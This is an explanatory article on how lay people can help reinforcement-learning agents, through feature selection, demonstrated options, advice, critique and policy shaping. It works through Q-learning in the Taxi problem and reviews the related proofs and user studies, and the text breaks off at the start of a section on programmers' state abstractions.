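# Non-expert people as advisers to reinforcement learners: choosing features, naming high-level actions and advising in natural language

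## How a reinforcement learner works and where a lay person can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, without being shown the right ones, and over many attempts it settles on the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. Learning is often slow because the agent starts with no knowledge of the task and has to try many actions that a bystander could have warned it against.

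The idea of teaching machines by giving them advice is about as old as artificial intelligence. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined teaching a machine the way one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a program meant to learn by being told. Much of the later research is aimed at people with no training in machine learning, who might point out which features of a situation matter, name and demonstrate useful high-level actions, or give advice in ordinary language. These kinds of help affect different parts of the learning algorithm, so this section explains the algorithm first.

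### The Taxi problem and Q-learning

A standard toy example comes from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000). A taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls. Four squares are named Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one of these four squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi starts on a random square and has six primitive actions, the smallest moves it can make: North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown. It loses 1 point for every action, earns an extra 20 for a successful delivery, and loses 10 for an illegal Pickup or Putdown. Delivery ends the episode, and a new one begins.

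The state is the full description of the situation at one moment, and each variable in that description is a state feature. Taxi has three state features: the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (four places, or inside the taxi) and the destination (four places). That makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. In the Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a software version of the problem, only 404 of these can occur, and the agent receives each one as a single number. State 116 means "one square south of Red, passenger on board, destination Red". State 117 is the same except that the destination is Green. A simple learner treats states 116 and 117 as no more alike than 116 and 400.

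A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To find a good policy, the agent estimates Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If its Q-values are correct, the best policy is to take the highest-valued action in each state.

Q-learning builds these estimates from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, 3,000 entries for Taxi, which can all start at zero. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

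Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that the taxi stands on Red with a passenger bound for Red. The agent happens to try Putdown. The reward is 20 − 1 = 19 and the episode is over, so no future value comes in:

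0 + 0.5 × (19 + 0 − 0) = 9.5

On a later ride the taxi is in state 116, one square to the south, and the agent tries North. The move costs 1 point, but the best entry in the state where it arrives is now 9.5:

0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 9.5 − 0) = 3.775

That move's entry rose, even though the move itself earned no positive reward, because it led to a state that already had a high entry in the table. With enough repetition, the two entries settle at 19 and 16.1.

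The agent also has to explore, or it would repeat the first thing that worked. Under one common rule, it takes the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Another rule, softmax, gives every action a probability that grows with its Q-value. Dietterich cites proofs that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, a condition that suggests how much trial and error learning takes.

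In one of the longer rides, the taxi starts at Green, and the passenger waits at Yellow and wants to go to Green. The shortest solution takes 18 actions (eight moves, a Pickup, eight moves back and a Putdown) and earns a total reward of 2. Credit for the reward moves back through the table by about one action per ride, so the agent needs about 18 successful rides along this route before the first move gets any credit. Most of what it learns doesn't help with a passenger who has a different destination, because every state on the way has a different label.

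### What the agent sees, what it can choose and what it tries

Dietterich observes that the taxi agent doesn't need to consider the destination until the passenger is aboard, because the destination affects how long the later ride will be but not which way to turn now. Anyone who has taken a taxi could tell the designer this. If the designer then drops the destination from the state while the passenger waits, this reduces 400 states (25 squares, four passenger locations, four destinations) to 100, and whatever the agent learns on the way to a passenger applies to all four destinations. A reduced description of this kind, which treats different states as the same, is called a state abstraction. Dropping the destination for the whole task would do harm, because an agent with a passenger aboard could not tell a ride to Red from a ride to Blue.

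How much there is to drop depends on how the designer described the task in the first place. Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz, in *Learning Options through Human Interaction*, gave their Taxi agent ten features for the same 500 states, among them whether the taxi is at the passenger's location, which follows from the two positions. (They also used other rewards, −1 for most steps and +1 for finishing, so scores from different Taxi papers are not comparable.)

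High-level actions enter elsewhere. They leave the description of the state alone and lengthen the menu of choices. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the idea its usual formal shape, the option, which has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which selects the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

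For "go to the passenger and pick up", I contains every state in which the passenger is waiting, π drives the shortest route and then performs Pickup, and β is 0 until the passenger is in the taxi and 1 from then on. A primitive action is an option that always ends after one step, so Sutton and colleagues could mix primitive actions and longer options in Q-learning. The update hardly changes. If an option runs for k steps, r becomes the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, and γ becomes γ to the power k.

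With this option and its counterpart, "go to the destination and drop off", the ride from Green to Yellow and back takes two decisions instead of 18, and on the second ride credit for the delivery reaches the first decision. Volunteers who played Taxi and could ask for better buttons proposed much the same pair. Dietterich points out that somebody has to supply the whole policy π, which can be difficult to program for real tasks. A lay person will not write that program but may well be able to demonstrate the policy by playing, and a learning program can then copy the parts of the option from the recorded play.

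Advice is a statement of what to do or avoid, which the person makes before or during learning. It can change what the agent tries without changing the states or the list of actions. For example, "Don't press Pickup unless you are where the passenger is" would spare an untrained agent many penalties. An agent that picks at random among six actions chooses Pickup or Putdown a third of the time, nearly always illegally, so it loses an average of about 4 points a step instead of 1. The agent can apply the rule by excluding Pickup when it chooses an action, and leave its table of values as it is. The update works as before, because the formula does not depend on who picked the move. The rule can also change the values themselves. Najar and Chetouani describe a 2004 system by Kuhlmann and colleagues that added a constant to an action's value when a rule was in favor of the action and subtracted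 a constant when a rule was against it.

In either case, something has to connect the words "Pickup" and "where the passenger is" to the agent's actions and features. This is called grounding, and it is easy to overlook in Taxi because the actions already have English names.

### Reward, critique and demonstration

Most research on human teaching has used simpler channels than these. The most direct is to let the person give reward, which the system adds to the reward from the task. Q-learning then maximises the total over the long run, and this easily goes wrong. Suppose a well-meaning teacher gives 3 points for every move towards the passenger and nothing for a move away. A step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the taxi can gain points forever by shuttling between two squares.

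People also use reward in ways the algorithm is not designed for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found in a user study that people rewarded a simulated robot both for what it had done and for what they wanted it to do next. When the researchers changed the robot so that people could guide it explicitly, a second user study showed significant improvements on several measures of learning. This is a good argument for giving people a separate way to advise, since they were already trying to do so through reward, which the algorithm could not interpret as advice.

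A critique is a judgement that an action already taken was right or wrong. Many systems have converted critiques into reward, but a critique is narrower than reward because it concerns only one action in one state. Some later methods therefore treat it as uncertain evidence about which action is best, an approach called policy shaping. Either way, a negative critique carries little information. In the taxi task, for example, it rules out only one of six actions.

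A demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a person took in them, gives the agent much more information. One demonstration of the long ride supplies a correct action for 18 states, though it doesn't directly show what to do in the other 386 that can occur. Demonstrating also takes more effort than giving instructions, which requires only a word now and then. The person has to perform the whole task through the agent's controls, which Najar and Chetouani note may be impossible for people with limited autonomy. A person demonstrates an option in the same way as primitive actions, but also marks off a piece of the task and names it.

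### A map of human advice

Najar and Chetouani use "advice" more broadly, for any teaching signal that a person can communicate without performing the task. This includes critique but not demonstration. They divide advice by how much its meaning depends on the situation. General advice makes sense outside any particular state and can be given before learning starts. Contextual advice makes sense only in the state where the person gives it, and concerns either what the learner should do next (guidance) or what it has already done (feedback). They also classify systems by the stage of learning that advice can affect: the reward, the values, the policy, or only the current decision. The Taxi examples in the table are illustrations, while the right-hand column follows the systems in their survey.

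| Form | Example in Taxi | Stage it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| General constraint | "Pickup is useless away from the passenger" | Values |
| General instruction | "If you are at the destination with the passenger, put them down" | Values |
| Guidance | "Try north or west here" | Decision |
| Contextual instruction | "Go north now" | Any of the four |
| Corrective feedback | "You should have gone north" | Policy |
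| Evaluative feedback (critique) | "Wrong" | Reward, values or policy |

The scheme still works reasonably well. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) sorts the algorithms in 134 articles by nearly the same four stages, but replaces the decision stage with "exploration process".

Two of the most important kinds of help here do not fit the map well. A person who picks features changes the states, which all four stages depend on. A person who names an option changes the set of actions. Najar and Chetouani do include options as "high-level instructions", commands that give a goal without the steps, but in that case the agent already has the option and the person only tells the agent to use it.

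Advice can depend on features that it doesn't mention. "Go north now" is easy to say, but the agent has to guess from context what the speaker knows: whether north is right because the passenger is to the north or because there is a wall to the west. A general rule states when it applies, but it is harder to write. According to Najar and Chetouani, its author needs to understand the task, the environment and the robot's sensors.

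### Three meanings of "non-expert"

That last requirement points to an ambiguity in the word "non-expert", which can refer to quite different kinds of ignorance.

"Non-expert" usually means someone without training in machine learning. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, writes of "people who are not ML experts". Chernova and Thomaz, in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, describe non-expert teachers as "domain experts but not robotics experts", so their non-experts are by definition experts in something else. *Machine Teaching* (2017) goes furthest, arguing that a teacher of machines needs knowledge of the subject but not the skills of a data scientist.

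A person may also be bad at the task, or at only part of it. Somebody might steer the taxi perfectly and still forget the Putdown at the end. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that skill varies between teachers and, for a single teacher, between parts of a task, while the leading algorithms of the time treated all human evaluations as equally reliable.

Finally, a person may not know what the agent can sense. A passenger could sensibly advise a driver to avoid the busy road, but an agent with no feature for traffic couldn't use that advice. Being skilled at the task or having a computer science degree doesn't solve this problem. Somebody has to describe the features to the person in words they understand, and Subramanian and colleagues made that an explicit condition of their method.

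Studies that describe teachers as non-experts usually mean that they have no machine-learning training. These teachers may still know the task very well. *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, by Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, treats the person who helps a robot sort groceries as a domain expert. This is reasonable, because anyone who shops and cooks has sorted groceries for years. People who have played Pac-Man can likewise be considered experts in that game. A good result with such people is evidence that lay people can pass on knowledge they have, but only weak evidence about tasks they know little about.

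### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these topics comes from proofs, experiments with people, simulations and records of use. Proofs, like the convergence results for Q-learning, cover every task that meets their assumptions. When a proof includes a human helper, the assumptions about the helper need the most scrutiny. Experiments with people test those assumptions directly, usually with a few dozen participants or fewer and on small games. Simulations replace the person with a program, which allows far more runs and exact control over the error rate, but they leave out boredom and any wording the programmer did not foresee. Krening remarks that many algorithms for learning from human instruction have been tested only with simulated feedback, with learning speed as the main measure, and tested Newtonian Action Advice with both simulated advisers and people. Records of use, such as logs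 of ordinary people correcting a deployed system, show what people do when no experimenter has asked them to teach, but they have no comparison group.

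## What can be proved about learning from imperfect human help

We can prove some things about human help without running experiments, such as how much smaller a task becomes when a person rules out some of its features, or whether an agent can recover from bad advice.

### Dropping features

If a situation has n features and each can take k values, there are k^n possible states. Dropping m features divides that number by k^m. *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration*, by Cobo, Zang and colleagues, uses a version of the arcade game Frogger that describes the screen through 306 cells around the frog, each with one of five contents. With five actions, a full table could need 5^307 Q-values, or about 10^215. If a person could say which ten cells matter, 5^11 Q-values, about 49 million, would be enough.

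The formula gives an upper limit, because features often overlap. The ten-feature version of Taxi still had only 500 states, so dropping a feature that follows from the others doesn't reduce that number. Overlap also makes it risky to ask a person about one feature at a time. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, point out that if a designer duplicates an important feature, the agent can do without either copy but not without both. If a person correctly calls each copy unnecessary and both are dropped, the agent loses the information.

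A deeper problem is that people and Q-learning may need different features. People will probably think of what they need to know to choose an action, but Q-learning works with values, and two states that call for the same action can still differ in value. Cobo and colleagues show the consequences in a small example, simplified here with numbers added.

In the start state, the agent can take action a1 or a2. Action a2 leads to state s2, where a1 earns 10 points and ends the episode. Action a1 leads to s1, where another a1 leads to s2, so this route is a detour. In both s1 and s2, a2 ends the episode with no points. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start and the detour 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The best action in both s1 and s2 is a1, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart to act well. Suppose the designer therefore drops the feature that distinguishes them, merging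 them into a single state M.

Now both actions at the start earn 0 and lead to M. Q-learning moves both entries towards the same number, 0 + 0.9 × max Q(M, a′), so it cannot learn that the direct route is better. The merger has broken the Markov property, the condition that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The effect of a1 in M depends on how the agent got there, and the agent no longer has that information.

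Monte Carlo learning still works in this example because it waits until the episode ends and averages the total reward that followed each action, rather than using the estimate for the next state. Once the agent has learned to take a1 in M, it records 9 for the direct route and 8.1 for the detour.

Jong and Stone give an example in which Q-learning learns the wrong action, which is worse than failing to choose one. One action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 3. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth at most 1. The same action is optimal in both later states, so a designer might merge them. The agent then can't tell the two states apart and learns to take the immediate reward, for a total of 2 instead of 3.

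In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize their earlier proofs for five types of state abstraction, which differ in what the merged states must have in common.

| What merged states share | Is the best policy for the reduced task optimal in the full task? | What Q-learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
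| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under optimal play | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Yes | May not converge, but its highest-valued actions are optimal |
| The best action only | Not always | Can converge to a worse policy |

A lay person who names the features needed to play well offers the type in the bottom row, the only one without a guarantee. This type is also the most tempting because it tends to leave the fewest features. In a small grid world that Walsh and colleagues built, keeping the values of all actions required three features (a color and two coordinates), and keeping the best action and its value required two. One coordinate was enough to identify the best action, but an agent that planned with only that coordinate found a suboptimal policy.

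Merging states with different values is not always harmful. If the taxi agent ignores the destination while the passenger waits, it merges short rides with long ones, which are worth less. But nothing the taxi does on the way to the passenger affects the destination, so Q-learning averages over the four possible destinations and still finds the shortest way to the passenger. In both of the failures above, the agent's own earlier action determined which of the merged states it was in. A designer could check for this dependence before using the features a person chose.

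Monte Carlo learning is not a complete solution either. Cobo and colleagues call it sound for merged states, citing *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994). However, *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives a task in which an agent learns from complete returns and still settles on the worst policy. From A, the agent can go left through B and D, for rewards of 0, 1 and −1, or right through C and E, for 0, −1 and 3. Right is better, with a total of 2 rather than 0. The agent cannot tell B from E, or C from D. If it goes right, it correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3, but it then also values B at 3, so left looks better and it switches. On the left it learns that D is worth −1, assigns that value to C as well,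 and never goes back.

This agent estimates the values of states and looks one step ahead, whereas the algorithm of Cobo and colleagues averages returns for each action separately, so in A it would compare 2 with 0 and go right. The example is still a reason not to treat complete returns as a general solution to merging. *Learning Policies with External Memory* also notes Littman's proof that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard when part of the state is hidden, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Cobo and colleagues claim no guarantee of optimality for their method, Abstraction from Demonstration, which infers the relevant features from recorded play.

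Jong and Stone suggest a more cautious approach, putting a doubtful abstraction inside an option. The agent ignores the features the abstraction leaves out while the option runs, and sees all the features the rest of the time. If the abstraction does harm in some states, the agent can learn not to choose the option there. The option also has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so the agent cannot get stuck in it.

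### Adding options or replacing actions

This safeguard works because the agent keeps its primitive actions. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) gives the argument. Any way of choosing among options comes down to some policy over primitive actions, so options can't raise the best achievable reward. They can't lower it either, however bad they are, because the agent remains free to use only primitive actions.

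If the options replace the primitive actions, the second step fails. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent may then be unable to find even a near-optimal policy. For example, the ride from Green to Yellow and back earns at most 2 points. If a volunteer demonstrates "go to the passenger and pick up" with four unnecessary moves, an agent that has only the volunteer's options will always earn −2 on this ride. If the volunteer also forgets the Putdown at the end of the other option, the agent will never deliver anyone. An agent that also has the six primitive actions can recover from both mistakes.

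Keeping the primitive actions alongside the options gives the agent more choices, and the same work notes that this can slow learning. Whether it does depends on the options. In an experiment in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017), an agent had to navigate between two rooms. A program had extracted two options, one for leaving each room. With both options and primitive actions, the agent reached the maximum reward in 100 episodes, compared with 4,600 for primitive actions alone. With options alone, it soon earned some reward but did not always reach the goal. This result favours keeping both, but the options were useful and the task was easy. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) presents the first analysis of regret (the reward an agent loses while it is still learning) for a fixed set of options, and gives conditions under which the options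 are guaranteed to reduce it. The argument that the optimum stays reachable does not guarantee this reduction.

Another safeguard is to let the agent abandon an option early. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) proves that, for a fixed set of options, ending them more often never makes the final solution worse, because the agent can switch to whatever is best at each ending. But more decisions mean more chances for error during learning. A designer could let the option run to its end if they trust a volunteer's demonstration, and otherwise let the agent reconsider along the way.

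### Following bad advice

Advice can also be wrong. Suppose the taxi is on Red, carrying a passenger bound for Red, and an adviser who has misread the map says "Go north". Red is in the top left corner, so if the taxi obeys, it hits the edge, loses 1 point and stays where it is. The correct value of Putdown is 19, and North's is −1 + 0.9 × 19 = 16.1. The damage depends on how the agent treats the advice.

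The agent could follow the advice a fixed number of times, say five in each state, and then go back to choosing for itself. Wrong advice about one state would then cause at most five bad actions, and an adviser who was wrong in all 404 states would cause at most 2,020. The convergence proofs for Q-learning still apply, because they only require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which a finite number of forced choices doesn't prevent. The agent also stops following good advice after five times, but what it learned from that advice stays in its Q-table.

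Alternatively, when the agent chooses an action, it could subtract a shrinking penalty from the value of every action except the recommended one. If the penalty starts at 10 and falls by 1 on each visit, it is 2 after eight visits. That is less than the difference of 2.9 between Putdown and North, so an agent with correct values now ignores the advice. The worse the advice, the sooner this happens. The agent must keep exploring in the meantime, or it may never learn what Putdown is worth. The penalty must also affect only the choice of action, without changing the learned values.

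It is hard to know how fast an adviser's influence should shrink, because a faster decay protects the agent more from a bad adviser but wastes more of a good one's help. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues tested three methods in which the influence of a simulated teacher's feedback decayed over time. They tuned the decay on small games, then used the same settings on a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states. All three methods had a negligible effect on the larger game because the influence faded long before the agent had learned the task.

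If the agent follows the advice permanently, it has no protection against bad advice. The taxi bumps into the edge forever, and its value in that state is −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10 instead of 19. Permanent prohibitions are usually less dangerous than permanent instructions because they leave the agent other actions to choose from, but permanently prohibiting Putdown would be just as bad.

### A program between the agent and its environment

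*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proves that permanent prohibitions can come with a guarantee if the adviser is approximately right. Its method uses a "protocol program" between the agent and the environment to pass on human help, and is designed to work with any learning algorithm without access to the agent's internals. The program passes states and rewards to the agent and actions to the environment, and it can change any of them on the person's behalf. For example, it can drop features from the state or give human reward by changing the reward the agent receives.

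To forbid an action, the program works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the program checks whether the person has forbidden it in this state.
2. If not, the action goes to the environment as usual.
3. If so, the environment never receives it. The agent gets the same state back with a low reward, and has to choose again.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid with lava pits, where entering the lava gives a reward of −200. A person watches and blocks each step into the lava. The program adds each blocked pair of state and action to a list and can then block it without help, so the person can stop watching once the list contains every catastrophic action. This is harder outside small grids. With a fast car, for example, the warning must come well before the crash, and in tasks with infinitely many states a classifier would have to recognize dangers that the person never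 labelled.

The guarantee assumes that the adviser has an estimate of every Q-value and that no estimate is off by more than β. In each state, the program forbids every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action is never forbidden, because at worst its estimate is β too low and another action's is β too high. A bad action may also be allowed, but only if its true value is within 4β of the best action's. The rule accounts for up to 2β of that gap, and the errors in the two actions' estimates account for up to β each.

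With the taxi on Red and β = 1, driving away from Red is worth about 13.5, which is 5.5 below Putdown, so the program always forbids it. North is only 2.9 below Putdown, so the program may allow it. Abel and colleagues conclude that the agent's whole policy is never more than 4β below the optimum, but their proof only limits the loss from a single action. An agent that keeps choosing North loses 2.9 each time, and these losses add up to 29, the difference between 19 and −10. In general, the limit for a whole policy is 4β / (1 − γ), or 40β in this case. A learning agent would presumably soon stop bumping into the edge, but because of its own learning rather than the adviser.

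The guarantee also requires numbers that lay people don't have. Someone who says "never press Pickup on an empty street" gives only a prohibition, with no estimate or β, and the program will enforce it even if it is wrong.

Advice given as reward has a stronger safeguard, which Abel and colleagues take from Ng and colleagues. The person, or a designer on their behalf, gives each state s a score φ(s), called a potential, and the program adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This never changes which policy is best, even if the scores are nonsense. It would have stopped the taxi in the previous section from collecting points by shuttling between two squares. If the square nearer the passenger scores 3 and the other scores 0, then with γ = 0.9 a step forward adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and a step back subtracts 3. Bad scores can still send the agent the wrong way for a while and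 slow its learning.

Because the program has to work with any agent, it can't use any information it might have about a particular one. The agent can't ask the person a question, and the person can't adapt to how the agent learns. There is also no obvious place for a new option, because the agent's output has to be one of the environment's own actions. Abel and colleagues tested their approach without a real person, using a rule that a lay person could easily state. In a Taxi task on a 10-by-10 grid, they blocked Putdown away from the destination, which improved the total reward of a Q-learner and dramatically improved that of another algorithm, R-MAX.

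### Policy shaping

The methods so far require someone to decide in advance how much to trust the adviser. Policy shaping instead calculates this from the adviser's labels. Griffith and colleagues assume that a person sometimes labels the agent's last action "right" or "wrong", and that each label is correct with probability C.

Suppose that an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action really is good, the probability of these labels is proportional to C^r (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r C^w. Before any labels arrive, let both possibilities be equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is good is then

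C^r (1 − C)^w / [ C^r (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^r C^w ]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w leaves only the difference D = r − w:

C^D / [ C^D + (1 − C)^D ]

For D = 2 and C = 0.8, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. For C = 0.55, it gives 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025) = 0.60. An adviser who is right 55% of the time still provides some information, but the agent needs a surplus of 14 "right" labels to reach the confidence it gets from a surplus of two at C = 0.8. At C = 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from the labels.

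Griffith and colleagues then also assume that only one action in each state is optimal, so evidence for one action counts against the others. The weight of an action becomes C^D multiplied by (1 − C) to the power of the other actions' summed D. In Taxi, if one action has D = 2, the other five have no labels and C = 0.8, the labelled action has a weight of 0.64 and each of the others has a weight of 0.04. The labelled action's probability rises from one in six to 0.76.

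The agent also estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning for this, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value. For each action, the agent multiplies this estimate by the probability derived from the person's labels, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If the labels give two actions probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, and experience gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.188 and 0.048, so the agent takes the first action with probability 0.8. If more experience raises its confidence in the second action to 0.99, the probability of the first falls to 0.14. The person's influence therefore declines as the agent gathers its own evidence, and nobody has to tune a decay rate.

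Policy shaping worked well in simulations on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger when labels were frequent. Griffith and colleagues measured the gain in total reward over an unaided learner across 300 episodes, as a share of the maximum possible. With a correct label after every action, policy shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best rival method gained 0.58 and 0.16. With labels that were right only 55% of the time, it still gained 0.21 and 0.16. With correct labels after only a tenth of the actions, the gain disappeared, though one rival method did far worse than the unaided learner. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later extended policy shaping to continuous states, again in simulation, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*.

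The researchers built the simulated teacher to satisfy the method's assumptions, but real people may not satisfy them. The method assumes that each state has only one optimal action, yet many Taxi states have two equally short routes, so a person could sensibly call two actions right. Griffith and colleagues had to deduct 10 points from any extra optimal action in their games to keep this assumption true. People may also react late, so that their label is applied to the wrong action, or say "right" to encourage what they hope comes next. They may say nothing because they approve or because they are bored. The method ignores silence, although Krening mentions later work by Cederborg and colleagues on how to interpret it.

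The agent also needs a value for C, which is unknown for a new person. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned little faster than without help. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues caution that overestimates can lead to a suboptimal policy. This can happen because, under the formula, a single "right" label at C = 1 makes the agent certain, and no amount of its own experience can reduce that certainty.

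The most doubtful assumption is probably that the person knows the right answer and makes only random errors. Random errors cancel out, so Griffith and colleagues can argue that enough labels will identify the best action unless C is exactly 0.5. But someone who misunderstands one part of the task will give the same wrong label every time the agent gets there, even if 80% of their labels are correct overall. After ten such labels, the formula with C = 0.8 puts the odds against a correct action at about a million to one.

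## Experiments in which lay people identify the features that matter

The kind of state abstraction a lay person is most likely to offer is a list of the features needed to act well. No proof covers this kind of abstraction, so only experiments can show whether it helps a learner. The simplest experiment is to show people all the features and let them choose.

### Asking people directly

In 2018, Bullard and colleagues had lay people pick features for a robot that sorted groceries into produce, snacks, food cans and jars, and beverages. The task was classification rather than reinforcement learning, because the robot only had to name the class of each object it saw, with no sequence of actions and no reward. The results show how well people can pick informative features, but not whether Q-learning would work with those features.

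The robot had 84 features for each object. Thirty people recruited on Georgia Tech's campus helped it, and they could handle the groceries, which were on a table. Ten people ticked the features that would help the robot tell the classes apart, and ten ticked features that it should ignore. The remaining ten chose three objects from each class as examples, and an algorithm inferred the useful features from these 12 objects. Afterwards, half of this last group also ticked useful features and the other half ticked useless ones, which gave two mixed conditions. The researchers had to exclude one person's data from this group, which left nine.

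They then trained classifiers on either 12 or 100 labelled images and tested them on 1,000 others. With 12 training images, automatic feature selection was not significantly better than using all 84 features. The automatic method kept every feature that carried any information about the class in the training images, and with so few images some will do so by chance. The features that people ticked as useful produced significantly better classifiers than automatic selection. They also produced better classifiers than the features left after elimination and those inferred from examples alone.

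With 100 images, automatic selection caught up and did about as well as the ticked features and the chosen examples. All three were better than no selection. The people who chose examples contributed little to this result, since 88 of the 100 images were random and an algorithm selected the features. Bullard and colleagues had expected people to be better at choosing examples than at judging a robot's sensor readings, but found the reverse when data were scarce.

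The list of features helps to explain why people did well. Of the 84 features, 67 describe where the object is and how the robot is positioned, down to the joints of its arms, and three describe the noise in the room. Only 14 describe the object's color, size, shape, texture or weight. Anyone who knows that an object stays the same when the robot moves its arm can discard most of the list at once, which an algorithm with 12 images can't do.

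Two years earlier, in *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz had asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower a similar question, with worse results. The robot had only 16 features, and 12 of them described the object, so common sense could rule out far fewer. The workers saw the names of the classes, either alone or with some pictures, and the robot used every feature that at least half of them ticked. For groceries, the workers' choices worked about as well as automatic selection. For emptying a dishwasher, where the robot had to distinguish bowls, cups, pitchers and plates, they worked worse on average than no selection.

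The workers could also name features missing from the list, and they asked for features such as material, hardness and a handle. A handle is a good way to tell a cup from a bowl, but nobody could express it by ticking boxes for height and volume. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the classifier and whether people could touch the objects, so the list of features may not be the whole explanation.

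In a follow-up to the 2018 experiment, 48 people filled in an online survey about three more tasks: playing Pac-Man, steering a robot through a crowd, and distinguishing fire from smoke and thermal reflections for a firefighting robot. For each task they saw a picture and ticked the features they thought most useful. Bullard and colleagues took the features that at least half of the people ticked and compared them with a list from an earlier source. The two lists overlapped well for Pac-Man and steering the robot but not for firefighting, where most of the features on the earlier list were statistics of a thermal image, such as skewness, entropy and dissimilarity. The researchers concluded that people can select useful features only if they can interpret them.

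This is plausible, but the follow-up didn't have any agents learn, so it measures agreement with other designers rather than usefulness. The Pac-Man list, which comes from a course project at Berkeley, includes the width and height of the grid. These never change within a maze, so they can't help an agent choose a move there. A person who left them out would have agreed less with the list without making their own features less useful.

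A single checklist also can't show that a feature matters only some of the time, as the destination does in Taxi. Correia and Lecue, in *Human-in-the-Loop Feature Selection*, avoid this problem by asking which variables are relevant in individual examples, though they ask domain experts and their task is again classification. Other researchers have asked people about features separately for each option, or had a language model choose the features. Bullard (2019), in *Managing Learning Interactions for Collaborative Robot Learning*, later studied robots that decide for themselves when to ask a person for features and when to ask for examples.

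### Ten people or a hundred cases

The statistics in the grocery experiment make the evidence about people look stronger than it is. Each of the ten people who ticked useful features produced one set of features. Bullard and colleagues trained ten classifiers with each set, on ten different samples of images, and entered all of them into a Mann–Whitney U test as 100 cases. This test ranks the cases from two conditions and calculates how likely such a ranking would be by chance if the cases were independent. These cases are not independent, because if one participant forgets to tick color, all ten of her classifiers lack that feature.

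A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of n people contributes m cases, and that ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same person. For conclusions about people in general, the nm cases are then worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

nm / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

With ten people, ten classifiers each and ρ = 0.5, this gives 100 / 5.5, or about 18. If the classifiers from one person always did equally well (ρ = 1), the result would be ten, the number of people. The true correlation is unknown.

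The 100 classifiers do show, more narrowly, whether these ten people's features would work with other training images. To find out whether another ten people would choose as well, the researchers could have averaged each person's ten classifiers and compared the averages. Ten people can be enough, because if each person's features had an even chance of beating automatic selection, the chance of all ten beating it would be only 1 in 1,024. The published results don't include individual scores, so readers can't check how many people's features beat automatic selection.

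The smaller groups give even weaker evidence. Only four people both chose examples and ticked useful features, but the test treats them as 40 cases. It treats the nine people who chose examples as 90 cases, even with 12 training images. This conflicts with the description of the method, in which each of them supplied one set of 12.

### Programmers who simplify the state

Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, tested human-made state abstractions directly in Q-learning. In their first experiment, they ran each participant's program 50 times and averaged the results, so each participant counted as one data point.

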